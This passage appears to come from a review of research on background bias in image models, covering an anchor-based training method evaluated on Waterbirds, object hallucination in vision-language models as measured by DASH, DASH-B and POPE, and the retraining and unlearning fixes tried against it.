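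Zaazou and Thomas tested the regularity by pasting random objects onto random backgrounds 300,000 times and comparing each scene's embedding with the sum of the embeddings of its object and background. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.72 for a transformer trained on ImageNet and 0.66 for DINOv2. These scores probably overstate how additive the embeddings are. Zaazou and Thomas note that natural images occupy only a narrow cone of the embedding space, so even the sum for the wrong object and background would point in roughly the right direction.

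The method, which they tried in May 2026 on both CLIP and SigLIP 2, has two stages before the usual training of a last layer:

1. Paste each cut-out object onto many random backgrounds and average the embeddings from an unmodified copy of the model. The average is the object's anchor.
2. Train the image network until the object's embedding lies close to its anchor on any new background.

They then trained the last layer on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had the matching background. The test set contained all four groups in equal numbers. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

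| Method | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text labels, unmodified model | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| Text labels, with anchors | 72.1% | 59.1% |
| New last layer, unmodified model | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| New last layer, ordinary training on the same pasted images | 71.4% | 76.8% |
| New last layer, with anchors | 91.8% | 92.7% |

Models trained without the method on birds with perfectly matching backgrounds did much worse than models using text labels alone. The method brought worst-group accuracy above 90 per cent, but only with a trained last layer.

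The Waterbirds training and validation sets contained no counterexamples, but the earlier stages used birds pasted onto random backgrounds, which must have included waterbirds on land. The birds and landscapes also came from the same two collections as Waterbirds. Ordinary training on these pasted images produced most of the improvement, and the anchors added another 16 to 20 points. The anchors also have to come from the model. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with two arbitrary vectors, one per class, worst-group accuracy was still 90.2 per cent on pasted test images but fell to 11.7 per cent on a real-world task.

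The method helped less on real photographs, but the improvement was still clear. It raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the unmodified models for two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal. In another set of photographs, it raised worst-group accuracy for telling cars from trucks by 30 points, although the pasted objects had included no trucks.

In exchange, the model becomes worse at recognising backgrounds, which matters if people also want to search for pictures of beaches. The method also needs cut-out objects, but 50 gave results within 3 per cent of those from about 5,000. The method can't remove a cue that is part of the object, such as the faces in CelebA.

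### Reporting an object that is not there

Backgrounds can cause models that answer questions in words to report an object that is not in the picture, an error known as object hallucination. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya tested this kind of model with shifted pictures.

Reporting a cow in an empty pasture is a different error from failing to recognise a cow on a beach. In the pasture, the background fits a cow but none is present, whereas on the beach the background conflicts with a cow that is there. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. If it answered "no" whenever it was asked whether an object was present, it would never report an absent cow, but it would miss every real one. Researchers therefore need to test it on pictures with and without the object.

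Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, searched the web for pictures that trigger such false reports. They used 380 kinds of object and asked questions of the form "Can you see a dining table in this image?", to which the model had to answer yes or no. For each object, the search went as follows:

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. In a second version, an image generator turns these into pictures and adjusts them until the tested model answers "yes" while a separate object detector finds nothing.
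2. For each description or picture, the software retrieves 20 similar real images from a collection of billions. It keeps those for which the model answers "yes" and the detector finds no such object.
3. It looks for 50 more images like each of these, keeps the ones that also mislead the model, and groups them by similarity.

For three models, PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, this produced about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 groups. PaliGemma reported ptarmigans on bare mountainsides and cellos in pictures of sheet music. The link is less obvious in some groups. For example, strings of beads made PaliGemma report a leopard, perhaps because some beads have a leopard pattern.

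When people checked 3,800 of the images found for PaliGemma, 5.2 per cent contained the object and 7.8 per cent were unclear, so most of the errors were real. But the search kept only images that misled the model, so the number of images does not show how often the error occurs in ordinary use. Other models made the same mistakes less often. On average, Qwen2-VL-72B made them on 18 per cent of the images and the much smaller 7B version on 19 per cent, so size made almost no difference between these two models.

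Augustin and colleagues also built a fixed test, DASH-B, from images that had misled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL into reporting an absent object. Two people confirmed that the object was absent from 1,341 of these images, and the test includes an equal number that do contain the object. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "no" for 76.7 per cent of the images without the object, and three models with public weights did so for 41 to 60 per cent. On POPE, an older test built from COCO photographs, the same three models were right about absent objects around 95 to 97 per cent of the time. POPE covers only 80 kinds of object, so it misses many of the scenes that mislead models.

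DASH does not isolate the background, because its pictures differ in many ways. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, from August 2026, describes a more controlled test. The unmodified model reported the object in 61.2 per cent of images where it had been masked out, 64.8 per cent of those where software had filled the gap, and 56.0 per cent of those that showed the object's usual surroundings but had never contained it. The last figure is the most informative, because a masked or filled area can still show the object's outline.

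Those rates need to be compared with how often the models report absent objects in general. The same paper's results on POPE, with absent objects picked at random, imply that the three models it tested (LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B) report an absent object in about 19 to 23 per cent of cases. A scene that fits the object therefore seems to more than double the rate, although the images in the two tests differ. These models also did worse on POPE than those that Augustin and colleagues tested, so the absolute rates may be lower with other models or wordings.

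Both studies tried to correct the error with further training. Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma to answer "no" on images from their search and "yes" on pictures that contained the object. Its accuracy on DASH-B rose from 56.4 to 68.0 per cent, but it became slightly worse on POPE and at writing captions.

The 2026 method, called unlearning, lowers the probability of "yes" for scenes without the object while preserving correct answers for pictures with it. In the controlled test, its three versions reduced false reports to between 12 and 23 per cent. The models also found more of the objects that were present in POPE, so they weren't simply answering "no" to everything. On 2,400 questions designed to expose misleading cues, the best version corrected 464 of LLaVA's wrong answers and made 18 correct ones wrong, mostly about objects that were small, distant or partly hidden.
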